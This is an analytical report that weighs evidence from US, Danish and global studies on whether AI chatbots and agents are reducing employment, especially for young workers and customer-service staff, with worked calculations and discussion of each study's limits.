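Other countries haven't seen a general collapse in work exposed to AI either. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark have accounted for a steady 20 percent of all working hours since ChatGPT appeared. It also cites a survey of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, in which generative AI was widespread but firms saw little effect on employment. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* cites a 2026 study by Bick and co-authors that found no displacement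 in the United States or Europe. As in the United States, these averages could hide losses among young people.

### Young workers in US payroll records

The best-known evidence of such losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026, revised in August). They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure score and compare employment in the more and less exposed groups.

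The sample shows no sign that AI is displacing workers across the economy. Employment in it grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives

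0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81,

so employment in the exposed groups was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If employment there had stayed flat, the gap would have been 11 percent. Some of that growth has little to do with AI. Home health aides, for example, are in one of the less exposed groups, and the number of young aides has grown. Graduates who take less exposed jobs because they can't find work as programmers also widen the gap.

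The gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026 by the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer. The 16 percent in the November 2025 version is not directly comparable, because it came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm.

Employment can fall this much without layoffs. Suppose a firm employs 40 people aged 22 to 25, ten of each age. Every year ten turn 26, and the firm hires ten 22-year-olds. If it hires only six one year, the group shrinks from 40 to 36, a 10 percent drop, although nobody has lost a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the decline came mainly from reduced hiring, as Raymond and Dillon found for junior programmers.

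The type of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data on Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which AI mostly does tasks for people from those in which it mostly helps people do them. Employment of young workers fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is some of the better evidence that AI plays a part, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would affect the two groups differently.

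*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised study, adds a possible explanation of why age matters. Young workers' employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge that can be learned from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Language models learn from text, so they may be better at replacing the first kind of knowledge. Base pay has hardly responded so far, but the pay data leave out bonuses and shares.

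### How much of the gap comes from AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work and for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, but other checks provide less support for it.

Adjusting for the education levels of different occupations shrinks the gap. This may be because demand for young graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. We can't tell from the payroll data which explanation is right.

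Some of the divergence also started before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was not just a return to normal. This supports their argument but doesn't rule out a slump in office hiring that began around the same time.

The ADP sample is another concern, because the gap is larger there than in national surveys. The sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. It also includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it misses jobs at new companies. If start-ups hire many of the young programmers whom older firms turn away, the gap overstates the loss.

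Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring matter because a firm may be cutting back on everyone, in which case AI isn't the reason it hires fewer young people in exposed jobs. But these estimates depend on how the researchers set them up. They became more sensitive to those choices after Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations, though they still pointed in the same direction. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with the broadest set of controls the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and other causes probably explain earlier declines.

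### Hiring in Census Bureau data

A US Census Bureau working paper, *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), uses government records that match employers with their employees, so it doesn't rely on one payroll company's customers. It compares industries within states instead of occupations. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent, after statistical adjustments, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries. The main cause of the fall was again a drop in hiring.

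The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover even if the number of jobs and openings does not. A firm with 100 young workers that hires 20 a year has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If it shrinks to 90 young workers and hires 18, the rate is still 20 percent.

The paper finds that unexpected interest rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment. It also finds some shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic, so it shares one of the ADP study's main weaknesses.

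The timing of the fall in hiring casts doubt on the idea that AI took over the work. In the Census data, hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms can have reorganised their work around it. By contrast, Raymond and Dillon found that hiring fell mainly in the third and fourth quarters after a firm's contract review, and Stanford's most cautious estimates show no significant decline until 2024. Some managers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but an unrelated slump starting in late 2022 would also have produced an immediate fall.

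### Danish workers and workplaces

If chatbots caused the decline, it should be larger at employers that adopted them. The ADP study does not separate these employers from others, but Humlum and Vestergaard do so for Denmark. In late 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics agency, then linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings and hours.

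Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction two years after ChatGPT's release. People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The study therefore used difference-in-differences to compare how earnings and hours changed after the release.

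The researchers found no effect on earnings, even among daily users or people who said that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. When asked directly, 97.7 percent of users said that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

About 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Around 8 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where the employer did nothing to promote their use, and about twice that share where the employer did. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks raise the demand for labour. Some of the new tasks users took on are of doubtful value, though. For example, many teachers reported that they now spend time detecting homework written by AI.

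The earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but there were too few of these users to raise the average. It is unclear whether chatbots helped them get the new jobs or whether people in new jobs find chatbots more useful.

Denmark has also seen a decline in young people's jobs in several exposed occupations. Their share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from a starting level of about 8 percent. But it did not fall detectably more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The data rule out an extra fall of more than about 0.33 points at these workplaces, which make up 43 percent of the total. Chatbot adoption by employers could therefore explain at most

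0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14

percentage points, or about a quarter of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the economy, or hiring freezes in anticipation of AI, may explain the rest.

This is strong evidence against large job cuts at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but weaker evidence against smaller effects. Many people used chatbots without encouragement, so the two groups of workplaces did not differ that much in chatbot use. About 7 percent of workers used them daily where employers did nothing, and 18 percent where employers encouraged it but provided no chatbot or training. If each daily user needed 10 percent fewer hours to do the same work, this 11-percentage-point difference would reduce total hours by only 1.1 percent, which is within the study's margin of error.

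The comparison also misses anything that affected both groups equally. If every employer hired fewer juniors because it expected AI to replace them, the difference between the groups would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this and checked for it by looking at whole occupations. The steady 20 percent share of hours makes a large general effect unlikely, but it is weak evidence about young workers in particular.

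### AI agents, share prices and job advertisements

The Danish data end in December 2024, before agents became common. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents using data from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 400 AI models. OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The paper counts a response as agentic if it ends with the model calling an outside tool, such as one that runs code or searches a database. Such responses accounted for 8.5 percent of tokens in September 2025 and 76.8 percent a year later.

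OpenRouter's data do not show how much each large company uses agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred exposure from share prices. For each listed company, they estimated

weekly return = a + β × growth in agent use + c × market return + error

from 26 weeks of data, with both returns measured relative to a safe investment. The number β, which they call the agentic beta, captures whether a company's shares do better or worse than the market would predict when agent use grows quickly. If β is 0.02, a week in which agent use grows by 36 percent more than usual adds about 0.7 percent to the company's return.

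They then compared these betas with the number of jobs 1,784 companies advertised online. Across all the months they studied, each extra standard deviation of exposure went with 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over the following six months. But a change in a company's prospects could affect both its share price and its hiring, so they also looked at the release of Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic's coding agent, on 29 September 2025. They fixed each company's beta just before the release and compared its average monthly job postings over the next six months with those from July to September. Growth was 4.73 percent lower for each extra standard deviation of exposure. They found no significant relationship between exposure and growth in postings in the period before the release.

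Growth in non-senior jobs was 4.54 percent lower per standard deviation, but there was no significant effect on senior jobs. Advertised wages did not fall. Growth in postings for people who could use AI tools hardly changed, while growth in other postings was about 5.2 percent lower.

These figures compare companies with each other, so they don't show how many postings disappeared overall. If postings grew by 5 percent at a company with average exposure, the 4.73 percent estimate would imply almost no growth at a company one standard deviation above the average and about 10 percent growth at a company one standard deviation below it. Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring, since firms can fill jobs without advertising them and advertise jobs they never fill.

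The main weakness is that a share price reflects what investors think, not what a company does. A company's shares may rise with agent use because investors expect it to save on staff. They may also rise because the company sells equipment to data centres or because enthusiasm for technology lifts certain kinds of shares. If companies whose shares rose for either of these other reasons were already about to slow their hiring, the study would wrongly attribute the slowdown to agents. Borri and colleagues adjust for industry and company characteristics, which reduces this risk but can't remove it.

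Twenty-six weeks is also very little data for estimating a beta, but the resulting random errors in exposure would usually make a real effect look smaller rather than create a false one. They are therefore less worrying than a hidden difference between companies. Borri and colleagues checked the betas against company reports. A company with one standard deviation more exposure was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5 percent. The betas therefore contain some information about agents, but probably not much.

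Two details make me hesitate to read too much into the result.

Job postings already grew more slowly at exposed companies in October 2025, the first month after the release, when the agentic share of tokens had risen only from 8.5 to 10.3 percent. In a separate analysis by industry, the largest estimated decline was in health, an unlikely place for coding agents to replace people first.

### Why the results differ

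The studies look at different places, periods and kinds of AI, and above all they compare different things:

| Study | Place and end of data | Comparison | AI in use | Result for young or junior workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US, June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | Chatbots, later agents | Employment 19 percent below less exposed peers |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | US, mid-2025 | More and less exposed industries | Mostly chatbots | Employment down 12 percent in the most exposed fifth |
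| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, December 2024 | Workplaces that do and do not encourage chatbots | Chatbots | No detectable difference |
| Raymond and Dillon | Multinational firms, June 2025 | Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | A coding assistant | Fewer hires in coding-heavy junior jobs |
| Borri and colleagues | US listed companies, mid-2026 | Companies with higher and lower agentic betas | Agents | Slower growth in non-senior postings |

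Young people's employment weakened in exposed occupations in both the United States and Denmark, so the American and Danish results conflict only over the cause. Comparing occupations can make a slump in technology hiring look like an effect of AI. Comparing workplaces within an occupation removes such slumps, but also any effect of AI that reached all workplaces. The true effect could therefore lie between the two estimates.

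National differences probably explain less. Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and Danish workers adopted chatbots about as quickly. But economic conditions in the two countries may have differed, so a similar decline in young people's jobs could have had different causes.

Raymond and Dillon's results are harder to reconcile with the Danish ones, because their study also compares firms but finds a fall in hiring. However, it covers programmers at large companies, where a coding assistant can do much of a junior programmer's work. The Danish limit of 2 percent applies to 11 occupations together, and the margin of error for software developers alone is much wider. The fall in hiring across all reviewed firms also equaled only about 2 percent of the technical workforce in a year, which would be hard to detect in total employment.

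The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots did little and agents are now replacing junior workers. Borri and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since exposure to AI in general did not predict fewer postings once they accounted for exposure to agents. The ADP data fit it less well, because the gap for young workers had already reached 15 percent by July 2025, when agents were still a small part of AI use. The gap grew by almost half a percentage point a month before then, and by a little over a third of a point a month over the next eleven months, while the use of agents rose sharply. If agents were the main cause, the gap should have grown faster in those months, unless their effect on hiring takes longer to appear or other pressures on young workers eased at the same time.

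## Customer service, where chatbots replace people most directly

SIEPR singles out two occupations, customer service and software development, when it describes the fall in young Americans' employment. Substitution is easier to see in customer service. UC Today's *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* points out that a chatbot that resolves a problem without a person joining the conversation does work that a support worker used to do. By contrast, the assistant in the productivity trial with support workers only suggested replies, and people still handled every chat.

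### What the chatbot takes and what it leaves

A support chatbot resolves routine requests, such as questions about delivery dates. If it is an AI agent, it can also process routine refunds. It passes everything else to a person.

The contacts that reach people are therefore harder on average. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the problems left for human staff in South Africa's outsourcing industry take longer to solve. As a result, the share of contacts a chatbot resolves overstates the share of labour it saves.

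Suppose a support centre gets 600 routine contacts a day, which take a person 4 minutes each, and 400 difficult ones, which take 12 minutes each. Staff spend 2,400 minutes on the routine contacts and 4,800 on the difficult ones. A chatbot that resolves every routine contact removes 60 percent of the contacts but only a third of the work. Staff then spend an average of 12 minutes on each contact instead of 7.2, so a manager who looked only at handling times might conclude that they had become slower.

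New recruits also lose the easy cases they used to learn the job on. J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, warns in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that companies could demand experienced workers while making it harder for workers to gain that experience.

### Fewer workers without layoffs

Support centres can reduce their staff without dismissing anyone by not replacing workers who leave, because many leave every year. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) puts turnover in US contact centres at 30 to 45 percent a year. At 30 percent turnover, a centre with 100 workers that freezes hiring loses a sixth of its staff in about six months and has 70 workers left after a year.

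The people who lose out are applicants who would otherwise have been hired to replace departing staff. According to Contact Center Pipeline, the number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 by early 2026. Employers still have to fill more than 750,000 of these replacement vacancies a year. Even if the whole decline had happened in a single year, employers could have achieved it by leaving one in seven of them unfilled.

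Job advertisements suggest that the weakness is specific to this occupation. The research firm Forrester notes in *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* that US customer service postings are roughly 10 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall are above theirs. AI may not be the only reason, because US companies have also been moving this work abroad.

Managers' own answers point the same way. Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, surveyed 275 heads of customer service, and Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports the results. Only 21 percent said that their organisation had reduced its human support staff because of AI. Those organisations had cut an average of 16.7 percent of the workforce over 18 months. Hiring freezes were much more common than forced reductions (45 percent against 20 percent). If all the organisations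 were the same size and the other 79 percent had cut nobody because of AI, the total reduction would be

0.21 × 16.7 = 3.5 percent.

The true figure could be higher, because managers may not think of an unfilled vacancy as a cut. In a survey of 321 service leaders a year earlier, 20 percent said they had reduced staffing because of AI (Gartner, 2025), but 63 percent in the same survey were shrinking their frontline staff through attrition (Gartner, 2026). Some of the leaders relying on attrition may have only just started. Others probably had fewer workers than before and still answered that AI had not reduced their headcount.

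In the newer survey, 7 percent of leaders said their organisation had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11 percent planned to do so within 18 months. Only 21 percent had cut staff because of AI, so if all the rehiring took place at those organisations, a third of them have already brought someone back. The percentages do not show how many people returned, because a company that cut 100 jobs and refilled five counts the same as one that refilled them all.

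Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, thinks companies rehire because they cut staff based on what they expected AI to do, before it had done it. Rehiring is therefore evidence that some companies cut staff too early, but it is little help in predicting whether they will cut again when the software improves.

### The worldwide decline and where people go

The broadest evidence of a decline comes from Revelio Labs, a company that estimates employment largely from online professional profiles. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, which it published in October 2026, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount fell year on year only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

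The decline began in high-income countries, which offshoring could explain. Offshoring cannot by itself explain a global fall, however, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila does not change the world total. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT's release it stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office hiring would not produce this pattern, but customers shifting from telephone calls to apps and websites might, even without language models.

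Revelio Labs also studied people who leave call centres in these middle-income countries for another job. It found that 10.8 percent move into technical support, software and data, or "customer success", which means helping business clients get more out of a product they have bought. Median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent in these moves. Half of everyone who changes jobs goes to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

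This would be expected if displaced workers were crowding into similar occupations, but it does not prove that they are. Many call-centre workers leave because they dislike the job, and the figures do not separate them from people whose work a chatbot took over. It would help to know whether people who left before 2023 did any better. If they did not, AI has increased the number of people moving to worse jobs, but not how much they lose by moving.

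### Why Philippine call centres are still growing

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, draws the opposite conclusion from employment in the Philippines, the world's largest call-centre employer. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Slok found call-centre employment there rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to 2 million. Slok thinks AI makes each call cheaper, so companies buy more calls.

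Part of the conflict with Revelio comes from what "call centre" covers. Slok's figure of 2 million matches employment in the country's whole outsourcing industry, which includes software and other IT services. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the contact-centre segment employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024. Even this segment includes accounting, human resources and other back-office work.

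The definition probably can't explain everything. Suppose 1.2 million of the 1.62 million workers dealt with customers, and their number did not change in 2025. The remaining group of 420,000 would have had to grow by 14 percent in one year to produce 60,000 new jobs, which is possible. If the number dealing with customers had fallen by 2 percent, the remaining group would have had to grow by 20 percent, which is harder to believe.

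Geography explains more, because the Philippines can gain jobs while the world loses them. If an American company closes a centre with 100 workers and opens one in Manila with 80, employment rises by 80 in the Philippines and falls by 20 worldwide. The US decline of 106,000 jobs since 2023 is larger than the 60,000 that Philippine contact centres added in 2025. Philippine growth therefore doesn't establish Slok's claim about demand, since work that moves abroad isn't extra demand. In the support-centre example from the economic models, a chatbot left the number of jobs unchanged only if purchases responded strongly to price.

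The sources of the data differ too. The Philippine figures come from industry associations, which have an interest in showing that the business is healthy. They may also count people who have no work. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) explains that Philippine employers can put staff on "floating status", a suspension of up to six months without formal dismissal. It describes cases involving about 400 workers at one company and allegedly at least 1,500 at another. These numbers are small next to 60,000 new jobs, though unions say that thousands are affected. Revelio's estimates can instead miss workers without an online profile, who may be common in newer centres outside the big cities.

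Slok also points out that unemployment fell between 2021 and July 2026, from 9 to about 5 percent in the Philippines and from around 7 to 6 percent in India. This is weak evidence, because both countries were still recovering from the pandemic in 2021 and call centres are too small a part of either economy to move the national rate much. The Philippine labour force is roughly 50 million people. If contact centres there had cut 5.3 percent of their jobs, matching the fall in Revelio's world total, and none of those workers had found other work, unemployment would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

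India's labour force exceeds 500 million, so even if a million call-centre workers lost their jobs and found no others, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. Slok's evidence from India is therefore consistent with call centres either growing or shrinking rapidly.

I think Philippine employment was still growing in 2025, but more and more slowly. According to Ammachchi, the outsourcing industry's total workforce grew by 8.2 percent in 2023 and about 4.4 percent in 2025. Ayeng puts growth in 2025 at 3.7 percent and gives a forecast of 2.6 percent for 2026. Contact-centre revenue grew by almost 7 percent in 2025 while staff grew by 4 percent, so the segment needed fewer workers per dollar of revenue.

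In July 2026, the industry's main association cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The lower figure is slightly below the size of the workforce in 2025. Punongbayan cautions against blaming AI for the whole cut. The old target would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year, far above what the industry was achieving, so the association was partly correcting an unrealistic plan. US proposals to discourage companies from using foreign call centres could also be making clients hesitate.

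Low wages may protect call-centre jobs in the Philippines for a while. Workers there earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of $2,866 in the United States, so replacing them saves less. But Western companies have tended to send their most easily automated work abroad. The steepest cuts are therefore likely to come in countries like the Philippines, according to a July 2026 Bloomberg article quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun*.

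### Uber, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Uber cut 10 percent of its customer service jobs in July 2026. A spokesperson said the company wanted "to simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI", The Star's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026) reported. Uber's app sends customers who seek help to a chatbot first, but The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026) reported that a memo to the team described the operation as "too complex and siloed" to build AI on. The cuts therefore seem more like a reorganisation to prepare for AI than a response to work that AI had already taken over. Uber also told remote staff to move to an office, which employers know will make some people quit.

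The Swedish payments company Klarna went further, and earlier. *AI shakes up the call center industry*, an Associated Press story available from Value the Markets, reports that Klarna replaced its 700-person customer service department with chatbots and AI in 2023, which saved money but had mixed results. Klarna itself claimed less. It announced in February 2024 that its assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents, which is an estimate of labour saved and does not mean that it dismissed 700 employees. In 2025, after complaints about quality, the company began recruiting people for support again, while the assistant continued to handle most chats.

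In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The bank withdrew the plan within weeks and called it an error, but later cut many more jobs.

The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. If a call takes 10 minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is a week's work for nine or ten people. The calls would have filled 45 jobs at 35 hours a week only if each had taken about 47 minutes.

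The Australian magazine Information Age reported that by May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without human help. Bloomberg's sources said the bank had by then shed hundreds of chat workers. They worked for a contractor in Johannesburg, so the bank could drop them without cutting any of its own jobs. They would not appear in a count of Australian layoffs or in the bank's answers to a survey about its employees.

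Klarna's reversal and Commonwealth Bank's reversal of 45 job cuts in Australia, often cited as proof that chatbots cannot replace support staff, involved the systems of 2023 to 2025. Commonwealth Bank's later cut shows how quickly such evidence goes out of date. Microsoft, which sells and uses this software, has reduced its support workforce from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. It still uses people for complex problems.

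### Why a company's explanation is weak evidence

An executive who announces layoffs has reasons to mention AI whether or not AI has taken over the work. Investors may prefer a company that automates to one that hired too many people or has weak sales. Bloomberg describes pressure on executives to show that they are embracing AI. Economists and industry leaders are sceptical of such announcements, and SIEPR lists correcting over-hiring during the pandemic and freeing up cash to invest in AI as other likely motives for the layoffs.

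With the second motive, AI causes the layoffs by costing money rather than by doing the work. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget within four months, according to NDTV. IBTimes UK's *Uber Cuts 23% of HR Team, Denies AI Was Behind Layoffs* reported that the company's chief operating officer said productivity gains were not keeping up with the spending. In June, Uber said that cutting almost a quarter of its human resources team had nothing to do with AI. Weeks later, it named AI as one reason for the customer service cuts. Both statements may be true, but an outsider cannot check either without knowing how much work each team had and who or what does it now.

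Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about AI, because announcing that a chatbot has replaced people can anger customers, unions and the remaining staff. Salespeople at several technology companies told Bloomberg that they routinely pitch call-centre AI as a way to lower labour costs, although the industry usually says in public that it makes workers more productive.

The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI can therefore be too high or too low, and there is no simple way to correct it. It also omits the most common way of shrinking a support centre, which is to leave jobs unfilled, because companies have no reason to announce that they decided not to hire. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say that AI affects staffing more through merged roles and avoided hiring than through dismissals.

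## Competition for the remaining jobs: evidence from freelance markets and hiring

When a company leaves a vacancy unfilled because of AI, the person it would have hired has to apply elsewhere. If many companies do this, competition for the remaining jobs should increase. Many job seekers say it has, but "increased competition" can mean several things, and chatbots do not affect all of them in the same way.

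### More seekers, more applications, or a different crowd

There may be more job seekers per vacancy, each job seeker may send more applications, or displaced workers may crowd into occupations that AI has hardly affected.

Suppose 150 people are looking for work, there are 100 vacancies, and anyone can do any of the jobs. If everyone sends 10 applications, employers receive 1,500, or 15 per vacancy. If everyone sends 40, employers receive 60 per vacancy. Each application is then a quarter as likely to succeed, but 100 of the 150 people still get a job, so the average chance of getting one stays at 67 percent. If the number of vacancies falls to 80, the average chance drops to 53 percent, however many applications people send.

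Crowding can happen even if the totals stay at 150 seekers and 100 vacancies. Suppose 50 of the seekers are writers competing for 20 writing jobs, and the other 100 are office workers competing for 80 office jobs. The writers have a 40 percent chance of a job and the office workers 80 percent. If 20 writers apply for office jobs instead, 30 people compete for the 20 writing jobs and 120 for the 80 office jobs. Everyone then has a 67 percent chance, so the office workers' chances have fallen from 80 percent.

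### Seekers per vacancy in the United States

In October 2026, the United States had 7.07 million unemployed people and 7.74 million job openings, according to Advisor Perspectives' *JOLTS and the Business Cycle*. That is 0.91 unemployed people per opening, which is low by the standards of the past fifteen years. The ratio was 4.0 in June 2011, 0.8 or 0.9 throughout 2019, 5.0 in April 2020 and about 0.5 in 2022, according to the monthly series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

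The ratio doubled between 2022 and 2025, but AI probably had little to do with the start of that rise. Openings peaked at 12.3 million in March 2022 and had fallen to 10.6 million by November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rise has also only brought the ratio back to roughly its level before the pandemic.

This ratio understates the competition unemployed people face, because people with jobs apply for vacancies too. Employers may also advertise "ghost jobs", which they aren't trying to fill. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) cites an estimate by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, that 18 to 22 percent of advertised jobs are ghost jobs. If a fifth of the official openings were ghost jobs, there would be 1.14 unemployed people per real opening. The true effect is probably smaller, because the official survey asks employers to count only jobs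 they are actively recruiting for.

Job openings rose by 214,000 in October, but the hiring rate stayed at 3.4 percent of all employees, the same as in September. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, points out that the increase in openings came largely from office work. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. This is evidence against the view that AI has already destroyed demand for office workers, but it is weak because it covers only one month, and especially because hiring did not rise with openings.

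The ratio of unemployed people to job openings also varies widely by state. In December 2025, it ranged from 0.5 in the Dakotas to 1.9 in California (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *0.5 unemployed persons per job opening in the Dakotas, 1.9 in California*, 2026). A programmer in San Francisco may therefore face heavy competition even when the national ratio is low.

### Recent graduates

If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, the effect should appear first among recent graduates. The New York Fed put the unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 at about 5.7 percent at the end of 2025. It had fallen to 5.2 percent by the third quarter of 2026, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), but was still well above the 3.6 percent of March 2019. Underemployment, the share of graduates working in occupations that don't usually require a degree, rose slightly to 42.5 percent,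 though some of these jobs pay well or lead to better ones.

Graduates' position began to weaken long before chatbots. Olson (2026) reports in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* that their unemployment rate overtook that of all workers in early 2019. According to HR Dive, Cleveland Fed researchers found that young graduates' advantage over young people without a degree has been shrinking since 2008. AI may have since made this worse, and by June 2026 the gap between recent graduates and all workers was the widest on record.

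In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, when AI was used much more widely at work than in earlier years. Using the government's household survey, they compared June to August with the same months of the previous four years, because graduate unemployment is always nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer. They found no jump, and unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree.

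Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't searching, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them made the unemployment rate almost 2 percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. A survey of this size could still have missed a modest increase.

This result and the 19 percent gap for young workers in the payroll records can both be right if graduates who would have become programmers took other jobs. AI would then affect which jobs graduates take more than whether they work.

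Remote work may also explain some of graduates' difficulties. According to The Daily Upside, New York Fed researchers attribute 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 to 3.7 percent, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points. The effects of remote work and chatbots are hard to separate because chatbots can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, but the rise began before AI had spread widely.

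The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes the weak job market for young graduates to a low rate of hiring across all industries. If AI were the main cause, hiring should be much weaker in industries exposed to AI than elsewhere. The information industry has lost jobs, but it employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates.

### Almost 300 applications per hire

Recruiters now process about 291 applications for every person hired, according to *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026), which uses data on 109 million applications from Ashby, a company that sells recruiting software. That is about 2.4 times the 121 applications per hire shown in Ashby's own chart for the first quarter of 2021, though below the peak of 319 in late 2024. Perry also gives a figure of roughly 100 for early 2021, which would make the increase nearly threefold.

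Between the first quarters of 2021 and 2026, the number of unemployed people per opening fell slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.1. If Ashby's customers are typical employers, most of the 2.4-fold increase in applications per job must therefore come from people sending more applications each. If they aren't, job seekers may also have moved towards the kind of company that uses Ashby.

Other recruiting firms report different numbers. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) gives 194 applications per hire, with averages ranging from 169 to 474 depending on company size. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* (2026) reports that hiring is 30 percent below its 2021 level. A fall of this size would raise applications per hire by 43 percent even if the number of applications stayed the same.

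Chatbots make it much easier to apply for jobs. Royle (2026) reports in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform* that job seekers can buy a tool for about $20 that automatically applies to large numbers of jobs. Employers respond by screening applicants with AI, and applicants then apply to even more jobs. Daniel Chait, the chief executive of Greenhouse, calls this the "AI doom loop".

One person cannot easily opt out of sending more applications. If 149 of the 150 seekers in the earlier example send 40 applications each and one still sends 10, her chance of a job falls from 67 percent to roughly 17 percent. She has to send 40 to restore her original chance.

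Application counts can overstate competition for jobs because one graduate can apply for many. Royle cites 1.2 million applications for fewer than 17,000 graduate jobs in the United Kingdom, or about 70 per job. That would mean two graduates per job if each applied for 35 jobs, or 14 if each applied for five. We can't tell from the number of applications alone which is closer to the truth.

Ashby's data do show where applicants now fail. In 2021, 7 to 8 percent of applications led to an interview, compared with 4.7 percent for business jobs and 3.6 percent for technical jobs in early 2026. People who get an interview are more likely to receive an offer than in 2021, though. Multiplying the two stages for business jobs gives

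0.047 × 0.104 = 0.005,

or one offer per 200 applications. For technical jobs, it is about one in 380. Most of the competition therefore takes place before an employer has spoken to anyone.

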